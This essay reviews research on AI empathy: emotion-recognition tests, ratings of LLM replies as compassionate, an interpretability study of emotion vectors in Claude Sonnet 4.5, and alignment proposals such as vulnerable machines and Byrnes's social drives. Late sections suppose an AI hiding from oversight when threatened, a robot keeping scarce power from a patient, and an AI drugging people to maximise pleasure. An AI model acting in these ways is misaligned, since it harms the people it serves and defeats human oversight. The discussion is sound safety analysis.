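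A more basic limitation of the tests is that the people in them, such as Alfonso, are fictional, so experts or psychological theories determine the right answers. A model may have learned those theories from its training text. Israelashvili and colleagues used a stricter standard when they compared observers' ratings with what each woman in their videos said she had felt. Researchers could give a model transcripts of those videos and score it in the same way. Schlegel and colleagues warn that real conversations are more ambiguous than test items, and that small changes in wording can disrupt a model's answers.

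### Replies that people rate as empathic

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared replies by a version of GPT-4 and by people to ten short descriptions of good and bad experiences. The human replies came from the five best of ten volunteers in two studies and from five crisis-line responders in Toronto in the other two. Across the four studies, 556 people judged the replies.

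Raters found GPT-4's replies more compassionate in all four studies. In the larger of the two studies with crisis responders, GPT-4 scored 4.08 out of 5 and the responders scored 3.47. Its lead was 0.83 points when raters didn't know who had written each reply and 0.38 when they did. The volunteers did as well as the crisis responders, so training doesn't seem to have helped much with a written reply to a stranger.

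*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of replies to patients, also found that raters judged the models at least as empathic as doctors in most of its eight studies of empathy. In one study, 64 patients gave ChatGPT-4's answers an average of 4.18 out of 5 and the doctors' answers 2.70.

These ratings depend heavily on how the replies are worded. Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked raters whether a reply was compassionate, whether it was impersonal and whether it reflected the emotion in the description. In the last study, raters also scored replies on things like paraphrasing the experience and asking about it, and GPT-4 did better on these too. None of the raters had lived through the experiences, and nobody checked the replies with a person who had. Suppose the widower in the waiting room had nursed his wife through a long illness and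 felt mostly relief, and some shame about the relief. A rater could give top marks to a reply about how empty the house must feel, even though it missed what was troubling him.

People's reactions to an empathic reply depend on who they believe wrote it, as well as on its words. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues report nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI model replied to situations that participants had described from their own lives, and the researchers told them that either a person or an AI had written the reply. People who thought it came from a person found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. A review of the wider research, *AI-Generated Empathy*, reports that people rate text by AI as more empathic than text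 by humans, but give it lower ratings when they believe that an AI wrote it.

A label doesn't change how accurately a reply describes a person, so misunderstanding isn't why the participants rated the AI lower. They seem to have wanted the writer to feel something, and even an accurate learned model may not provide that.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

A model's correct answers and kind replies reveal little about how it produces them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperate, and recorded its activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave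 them an emotion vector, a pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion.

The vectors responded to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user writes that he feels great because Tylenol has taken away all his pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still said he felt great. The model represented an emotion that fit the user's situation better than his own did, much like Hoffman's adult who is sad for a child who doesn't know her diagnosis.

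The vectors also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. In another test, a user believed his paintings predicted disasters. Normally, the model suggested that he was noticing coincidences and that he might talk to someone about his anxiety. With the "loving" vector added, it wrote about his gift and encouraged him to paint hopeful scenes. Raters might well have found this reply warmer, but it would have left him worse informed about his situation.

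Self-simulation starts with the observer's own state, but the model seems to have started with other people's. It probably learned to represent emotions in order to predict what people in texts would do, and further training then taught it to answer as a character, the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of representations for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. Both sets work the same way whether the speaker is the user, the Assistant or someone in a story, so the model doesn't appear to have a special set for itself.

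During one long programming task, the "desperate" vector became active when the Assistant noted that it had already used 501,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and had to be efficient. Here a concept of desperation learned from people became active in response to a shortage of compute, whereas one might expect a machine with limited compute to use its own shortage to understand human desperation.

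None of this establishes that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues say repeatedly. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that is modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion and that depends on these representations. They also found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. This is an important difference from human emotions, since someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model can use earlier text to recover what a person was feeling, but the researchers found no clear sign of a lasting mood, though their methods could have missed one.

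They didn't extract vectors for needs such as hunger, tiredness and physical discomfort, but they presume that the model represents these too, since people write about them. A "hungry" vector might become active when the woman in the waiting room mentions that she hasn't eaten since yesterday, and help the model predict that she will snap at the receptionist. It would do this without any variable in the model running low.

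### Whether the model borrows human experience

A defender of simulation theory could reply that the model still relies on self-simulation, but indirectly, through the writing it learned from. Some of that writing came from people who had been hungry, and some from novelists who drew on their own experience of hunger to imagine starving characters.

This is largely right about where the information came from. The blind woman knows that bananas are yellow because somebody saw one. But it doesn't follow that the model simulates anything. Suppose a restaurant asks a hundred diners to rate how painful each of its chilli dishes is to eat, and prints the averages on the menu. A waiter who reads out the numbers is relying on what the diners felt, but he isn't tasting anything or imagining that he is.

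The model does more than the waiter, because it can respond to situations that nobody has described in quite the same way. Whether this counts as simulation could depend on whether its own state contributes to its judgements, as a woman's numbed mouth would lower her estimate of someone else's pain. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Reichman and colleagues, who changed how models perceived emotion by altering their emotion representations. This seems similar to the effect of the numbed mouth, but the woman feels things with her mouth whether or not she is judging someone else, while the model uses the same representations for everybody. Altering them may be more like changing its understanding of the word "sad".

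If the model does draw on human experience, its predictions could also repeat human mistakes, such as underestimating hunger or hardship once it has passed, because most accounts of famine, labour or unemployment come from people who wrote them afterwards, when they were fed, rested or back at work. Researchers could check this by comparing the model's predictions with what people report hour by hour during a fast. People also write about needs they have never had. Many men have written childbirth scenes, and a woman with congenital insensitivity to pain could write a convincing scene about a broken leg.

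If this reply is right, someone must have had the need, but it doesn't have to be the observer. The care robot could then model the woman's hunger, the boy's pain and the widower's grief from other people's reports, as long as those reports covered people like them, which they may not. Schlegel and colleagues point out that their tests came from Australia and Switzerland and that the models' training text is largely Western. If the woman grew up where polite guests refuse food twice before accepting, a robot that had learned only from people who accept at once might take her first refusal to mean that she wasn't hungry.

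Reports can also be missing. When the first patients take a new drug and feel a craving that nobody has described, neither the robot nor a nurse who has never taken the drug can look the craving up. Another patient on the drug would start out knowing more about it. But even if nobody else has had the craving, the robot could still learn about it from the patients it is trying to help, by asking them or noticing what settles them, much as the simulated helper discovered its partner's preferences by trying things out.

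## From modelling a need to caring about it

A robot could learn from other people's reports that the woman in the waiting room is hungry and likely to snap at someone, and use this only to avoid her. In *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues argued that machines which read people without feeling for them are dangerous, and concluded that a safe machine must itself be vulnerable to harm.

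### The argument for vulnerable machines

Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent that reads other people's feelings without sharing them resembles a sociopath, and is dangerous for the same reason.
2. An agent can share a feeling only if it has states of its own that can be good or bad for it.
3. A machine has such states only if it is vulnerable.

Together these imply that a safe machine must be vulnerable. In Crable's account of this research, human sociopaths also learn to respond to emotions only intellectually, and this does little to stop them from harming people. An AI might be worse, since it has no pain or fear of death to restrain it. The psychologist Jonas Kaplan adds that a flexible system will meet situations its designers didn't foresee. They can't write a rule for each one, but shared feeling might guide the system when no rule applies.

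The legal scholar Elina Nerantzi compares the emotional language of some AI agents to that of Jack Abbott, a convict who wrote that he knew certain emotions only through words and reading. The comparison describes what a machine may lack better than it predicts what the machine will do. Abbott killed a man in a quarrel soon after leaving prison. A lack of fellow feeling may have made the killing easier, but he also had a temper, which a machine need not have.

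One objection is that reading feelings without sharing them isn't dangerous in itself. Crable gives the example of a program that schedules operations and starts putting patients whose insurance pays more ahead of the sickest patients. The program goes wrong because it ranks patients by payment. The hospital could correct it by making it rank them by illness instead, and the program wouldn't need to be able to suffer for this to work.

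People also treat others well for reasons other than fellow feeling. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Daniel Batson suggests that they may act for the good of a group, or to uphold a principle such as fairness. A benefits clerk who feels nothing for the applicants may still treat them all alike because she thinks it would be wrong not to. It is less clear whether anyone can give a machine a principle that reliable. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student who works with Kaplan, told Crable that chatbots easily took on callous personas when prompted, but that strongly prosocial prompts only made them "kind of neutral". Her results are a reason to doubt that prompting would work, though she did not compare it with giving a machine vulnerability.

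Another objection is that sharing doesn't require states of one's own. Antonio Damasio says that an empathic AI must plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Coupling does this, and it is what made Yoshida and Man's agents help. A machine with no needs would have no drive of its own to reduce, but if it gave its partner's drive some weight w, it would still get a reward whenever that drive fell, and so have a reason to help. Yoshida and Man's agents used their own states to read their partner's expression, but a learned model could do that instead.

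Adding a number to a formula isn't sharing a feeling, and a defender of the argument could object on those grounds. But the argument is about safety, so the defender would have to show that sharing the feeling makes an agent safer than adding the number does.

The premise that only vulnerable machines have states that are good or bad for them can also be disputed, since Demin and colleagues define sentience without mentioning needs. But a machine that only saw colours might not mind anything that happened to it, so this premise seems harder to deny than the other two.

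Even if all three premises are true, they show that vulnerability is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient. People with psychopathy are as vulnerable as anyone else. Giving a machine something to lose also gives it a new motive. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), a blog post about Man and Damasio's proposal, says that AI had been little cause for worry because it had no survival instinct, and that giving it one would "open the door to those dangers". Man and Damasio's answer was to give the machine empathy as well, so the safety of their proposal depends on whether a machine that has needs will come to care about other people's.

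### Why people care about a puppy

In people, likeness contributes little to the step from modelling a need to caring about it. Batson's early experiments raised empathy by telling participants that a sufferer had values and interests like theirs, which suggested that people feel concern for strangers because of such similarities. Batson, Lishner, Cook and Sawyer tested this explanation in *Similarity and Nurturance* (2005) and found that participants felt more concern for a child, a dog or a puppy than for an adult similar to themselves. If concern simply increased with likeness, they should have felt the most for the adult.

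The child and the puppy still have a lot in common with the participants, such as getting hungry and feeling pain when they break a leg. So the experiment is evidence against the idea that people feel more concern for those who are more like them, but it didn't test whether people would feel anything for a creature with none of their needs.

On Batson's account, concern requires the observer to see that the other is in need and to value the other's welfare for its own sake. Suppose a woman finds a young bird under a hedge. She sees that it can't fly and that a cat is watching it, and she wants it to live. She has never needed to fly, and she doesn't have to imagine needing to before she picks the bird up. Likeness can matter on this account, because people may value those who resemble them, but they can also come to value others for different reasons.

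The British Psychological Society's *The psychology of altruism* likewise treats caring about someone's welfare as the most direct cause of altruism, with empathy contributing indirectly, mainly by arousing sympathy or moral concern. It also warns that moral beliefs can lead people to care about some and attack others, and gives terrorists as an example. A terrorist may grieve with families on his own side and bomb families on the other, although both have the same needs.

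The psychologist Stephanie Preston, who developed the perception-action model with de Waal, offers an explanation in *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013) for why a helpless creature would arouse more concern than one's equal. She argues that human altruism grew out of the kind of care that rats give to pups. Mother rats carry stray pups back to the nest, including pups that aren't their own. Female rats that have never given birth tend to avoid pups at first, but many begin to look after them after some days in their company. On this account, human altruism should be strongest when the target is helpless and in distress, and needs immediate help that the observer knows how to give.

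This explains the puppy's advantage over the adult. It may also explain why visitors to the waiting room would rush to the boy if he fell off his chair but leave alone the widower, whom they don't know how to help.

A nursing mother may not be hungry when her baby needs milk. Her own hunger doesn't make her feed the baby, since a rat that avoids pups gets just as hungry as one that retrieves them. If Preston is right, mammals care for their young because evolution gave them a system for it that is separate from hunger. A designer who gave a machine only the need to stay charged would copy hunger but leave out the system that produces care.

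### Trout, octopuses and teddy bears

People feel less for species more distantly related to them. In *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) asked 3,500 people in an online survey to choose between photographs of very different organisms, with some questions about empathy and others about compassion. People felt less empathy for a species the longer ago its ancestors had split from those of humans, until the scores levelled off at a minimum. Compassion followed much the same pattern, although people made those choices less spontaneously.

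This is strong evidence that some kind of likeness matters, but probably not likeness of needs. A trout needs food, oxygen, a tolerable temperature and an intact body, much as a chimpanzee does. The two differ far more in outward expression. A trout has no eyelids or eyebrows, and an angler doesn't hear it cry out when the hook goes in.

*Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (Ragusa, 2025) attributes the preference largely to faces, eyes, voices and movements that resemble ours, along with bonding hormones and the animals children meet in stories and at home. Ragusa adds that people often feel more compassion once they learn how intelligent octopuses are, or that some fish look after their young. Watching a film about an octopus improves the viewer's learned model of the animal, and in this case the better model seems to increase concern, even though the octopus's needs are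 no more like the viewer's than before.

A teddy bear is an even clearer case, because it has a face but no needs, and small children still worry about it.

According to *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings*, autistic people's ratings of their own empathy differ from other people's mostly when the target is human. Autistic people share more needs with humans than with any other species, so a lack of shared needs can't explain the difference. They may find human expressions harder to read, or they may rate their empathy for people low because they have so often heard that they lack it.

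Photographs can't fully separate these explanations, because closely related species tend to look alike and live in similar ways. Researchers could show people the same injured animal with its face visible and with it hidden. If concern fell when the face was hidden, expression would have to be part of the explanation, since the animal's needs and ancestry would be the same in both pictures.

### Knowing a need and giving it weight

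Concern for another's needs can vary separately from accuracy about them. Children who worry about a teddy bear care a great deal but are wrong about what it needs, while a confidence trickster may be right about what his victim needs and not care. In an artificial agent, concern corresponds to the weight w that the agent gives to the other's drive.

| | Gives weight to the person's need | Gives it no weight |
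|---|---|---|
| **Accurate estimate** | Useful help: the care robot sees that a patient is cold and brings a blanket | Exploitation: a sales program works out when the widower is loneliest and rings him then |
| **Inaccurate estimate** | Misdirected help: the robot turns the heating down because its own processor likes the cold | Indifference: the program neither notices the widower nor bothers him |

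If the company behind the sales program made it better at recognizing loneliness, the widower would be worse off. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues are right to worry about researchers who improve only how well agents read emotions, because an agent that gives no weight to people's needs can do more harm the better it understands them.

But the sales program exploits the widower because it has something to gain from him. A program that understood him equally well, gave his welfare no weight and had nothing to sell would leave him alone. Making a machine vulnerable gives it something to gain, such as power or a spare part. If designers did this before the machine gave people's welfare the right weight, they would make exploitation more likely.

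Increasing the weight w doesn't correct a bad estimate either. The agent that read its partner's silence as fullness got a negative reward of 0.015 for feeding it. Raising w from 0.5 to 1 would double the negative reward to 0.03, which would discourage the agent even more from feeding a starving partner.

### When shared distress drives the observer away

Someone who shares another's distress can relieve their own by helping, but often also by leaving. In a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues, students watched a young woman they believed was receiving electric shocks, and were given the chance to take her place. If they refused, some would have to keep watching, while others could leave. When the students thought she was unlike them, 64 per cent offered to take her place if they had to keep watching, but only 18 per cent if they could leave. When they thought she was like them, 82 per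 cent offered if they had to keep watching and 91 per cent if they could leave.

The students who thought she was unlike them seem mostly to have wanted relief for themselves. The others wanted the shocks to stop, and leaving wouldn't have achieved that. There were only 11 students in each group, but the difference is very large. This experiment does favour likeness, although the likeness was in values and interests, and all the students could feel an electric shock.

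Escape also bears on an old argument that altruism is impossible. Auguste Comte introduced the word "altruism", and Batson (1991) recounts how some philosophers objected to his idea. They argued that anyone who wants to benefit another is pleased to succeed, and so is really acting for the pleasure. Someone could say the same of a coupled agent, which helps because helping brings it reward. A useful test is whether the agent would take the same relief if it were available without helping.

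Simple coupling could fail this test. Suppose an agent's partner is 0.9 below its set point. With a weight of 0.5, the partner adds 0.5 × 0.9², or 0.405, to the agent's drive. Giving the partner food worth 0.1 lowers this to 0.32, a reward of 0.085. But if the agent's drive included only partners it could see, turning away would remove the whole 0.405, nearly five times the reward for feeding the partner. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents never had this choice, because the simulation added the partner's drive whatever they did.

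Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks people face the same temptation. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he describes what he calls Sympathy Reward, an inborn tendency to feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when a friend seems to suffer. It gives people a reason to relieve suffering but also a reason not to notice it. They can turn away, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter, or persuade themselves that he is doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people do so partly because they enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion.

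He also points out that closing your eyes doesn't stop you being afraid of a spider you know is there. A coupled agent's drive could likewise depend on what it believed about its partner, and not just on what it could see. The agent would then gain nothing by turning its back, though it could still gain by believing that its partner had probably found food.

An observer who felt no distress at someone's suffering would not need to turn away to relieve it. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) notes that people tire of empathizing and tend to avoid it with strangers, whereas ChatGPT's expressions of empathy showed neither tendency in the paper's tests. Continuing to write kind replies isn't the same as concern, but distress can keep a person from offering even kind words, as when a night nurse is too upset to go back into a patient's room.

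### When a machine and a person need the same thing

Needing the same thing makes it easiest for one agent to understand another's need, but it can also make them compete. The care robot's need for electricity plays the same role as the hungry woman's need for food, but the robot can't eat, so it can give her all the food there is and lose nothing. It could still compete with people for electricity, because they depend on it too.

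Suppose, to invent a case, that the mains fail and a hospital's generator can supply one unit of power. A patient's breathing machine needs one unit, and so does the robot. If the robot keeps a share x, it is short by 1 − x and the patient is short by x. A coupled robot tries to make

(1 − x)² + w × x²

as small as possible, which it does by keeping x = 1/(1 + w). With a weight of 0.5, the one that Yoshida and Man used, it keeps two-thirds of the power. The patient gets one-third, which would probably not keep him alive. If the robot gives his need the same weight as its own, it still keeps half. Its weight on his need would have to be 9 before he got nine-tenths.

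If the robot did not need power, the first term would disappear, and the robot would give him all the power at any weight above zero. It keeps some only because it has the need that was supposed to help it care about him. The same conflict could arise over compute if the robot ran on the computers that analyse the hospital's scans.

Designers could forbid the robot to use the generator, or threaten to switch it off if it did. But Crable reports that threats may only encourage an AI to avoid detection. A machine that cared about its own survival would have more reason to do so than one that didn't.

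### Maternal instincts

Some researchers would rather build in care directly than hope that it develops from a machine's own needs. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He expects machines to become much more intelligent than people and doesn't believe people can keep them submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He said he didn't know how to build such an instinct.

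The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with him at the same conference. She wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to decide for themselves. A mother takes scissors away from her toddler without asking him, and few adults want a machine to treat them like that. A motherly robot might keep bringing the hungry woman soup even after she says she would rather wait and eat at home.

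Hinton's proposal fits Preston's account of the origins of altruism, since it treats care as a separate system and doesn't require the carer to need what the baby needs. But the system in rats involves particular hormones and brain circuits, and calling it an instinct doesn't specify what an engineer should write in its place.

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* suggests that empathy may also arise without anyone programming it in, in a system that learns to predict what will be good or bad for it. A system that has learned that a crushed finger is bad might respond in the same way to the sight of someone else's crushed finger.

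Byrnes doubts that this would last, because the system would soon learn that other people's crushed fingers don't hurt it and stop responding. Preston and de Waal's rats provide some evidence for his view, because those that had never received shocks soon got used to seeing another rat receive them.

### Byrnes's attempt to write the instinct down

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes tries to work out how the human version might operate. He starts from the problem that the older parts of the brain, which produce drives, don't represent the concepts people learn during their lives. For example, the thought that Zoe is stressed somehow has to affect a part of the brain that has no concept of Zoe.

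His proposed solution resembles Yoshida and Man's self-decoder. Part of the brain learns to predict a person's bodily reactions from their own feelings, and it learns only while they are attending to their own body. When the person notices Zoe, that attention lapses for a fraction of a second. Any feeling represented in that moment is likely to be Zoe's, and the predictor predicts the same bodily reaction as it would if the feeling were the person's own.

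So far this only lets the observer read Zoe's feelings. He finds her distress unpleasant if his brain classes her as a friend, but the same circuit makes it enjoyable if his brain classes her as an enemy, so the coupling w can be negative. An observer who reads people through his own feelings could use that ability to comfort or torment them. Byrnes says he is much less sure of this part of his theory than of the parts about learning, and nobody has yet located the circuit.

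In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers how to give something similar to a future AI that learns as the brain does. He would keep Sympathy Reward and a related Approval Reward, which makes people want others to think well of them, and leave out the pleasure in an enemy's suffering. The AI would need concepts of human emotions that its programmers could connect to these rewards. It might have human-like emotions and use them to recognize emotions in people, as he thinks humans do. Or it might form concepts of emotion by learning to predict what people do in a great many videos, and the programmers would then find and label those concepts.

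Byrnes leans towards the videos. With them, the AI would understand the hungry woman through a learned model, without ever having been hungry itself, and its reward would fall when she seemed unhappy. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors suggest that programmers can find concepts like unhappiness in a language model, though a brain-like AI might organize them differently.

He expects a lot to go wrong. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might try to make people feel as good as possible, for example by strapping them to tables and giving them heroin. Adding Approval Reward should restrain it, since people would disapprove. But people sometimes behave well partly because they might get caught, and a far more powerful AI might not have that worry. It might also care about the wrong things, such as teddy bears, and do less for people as a result.

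If programmers keep labelling the AI's concepts, it may eventually reach situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the AI will keep learning, and its concept of distress may drift from the one they labelled. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and hasn't found a third.

He also hasn't decided whether the AI needs any human-like emotions. He hopes to make it honest by starting from something it enjoys for its own sake, such as clearing up its own confusion, and letting this grow into pride in telling other people the truth. He isn't sure that would work without such emotions.
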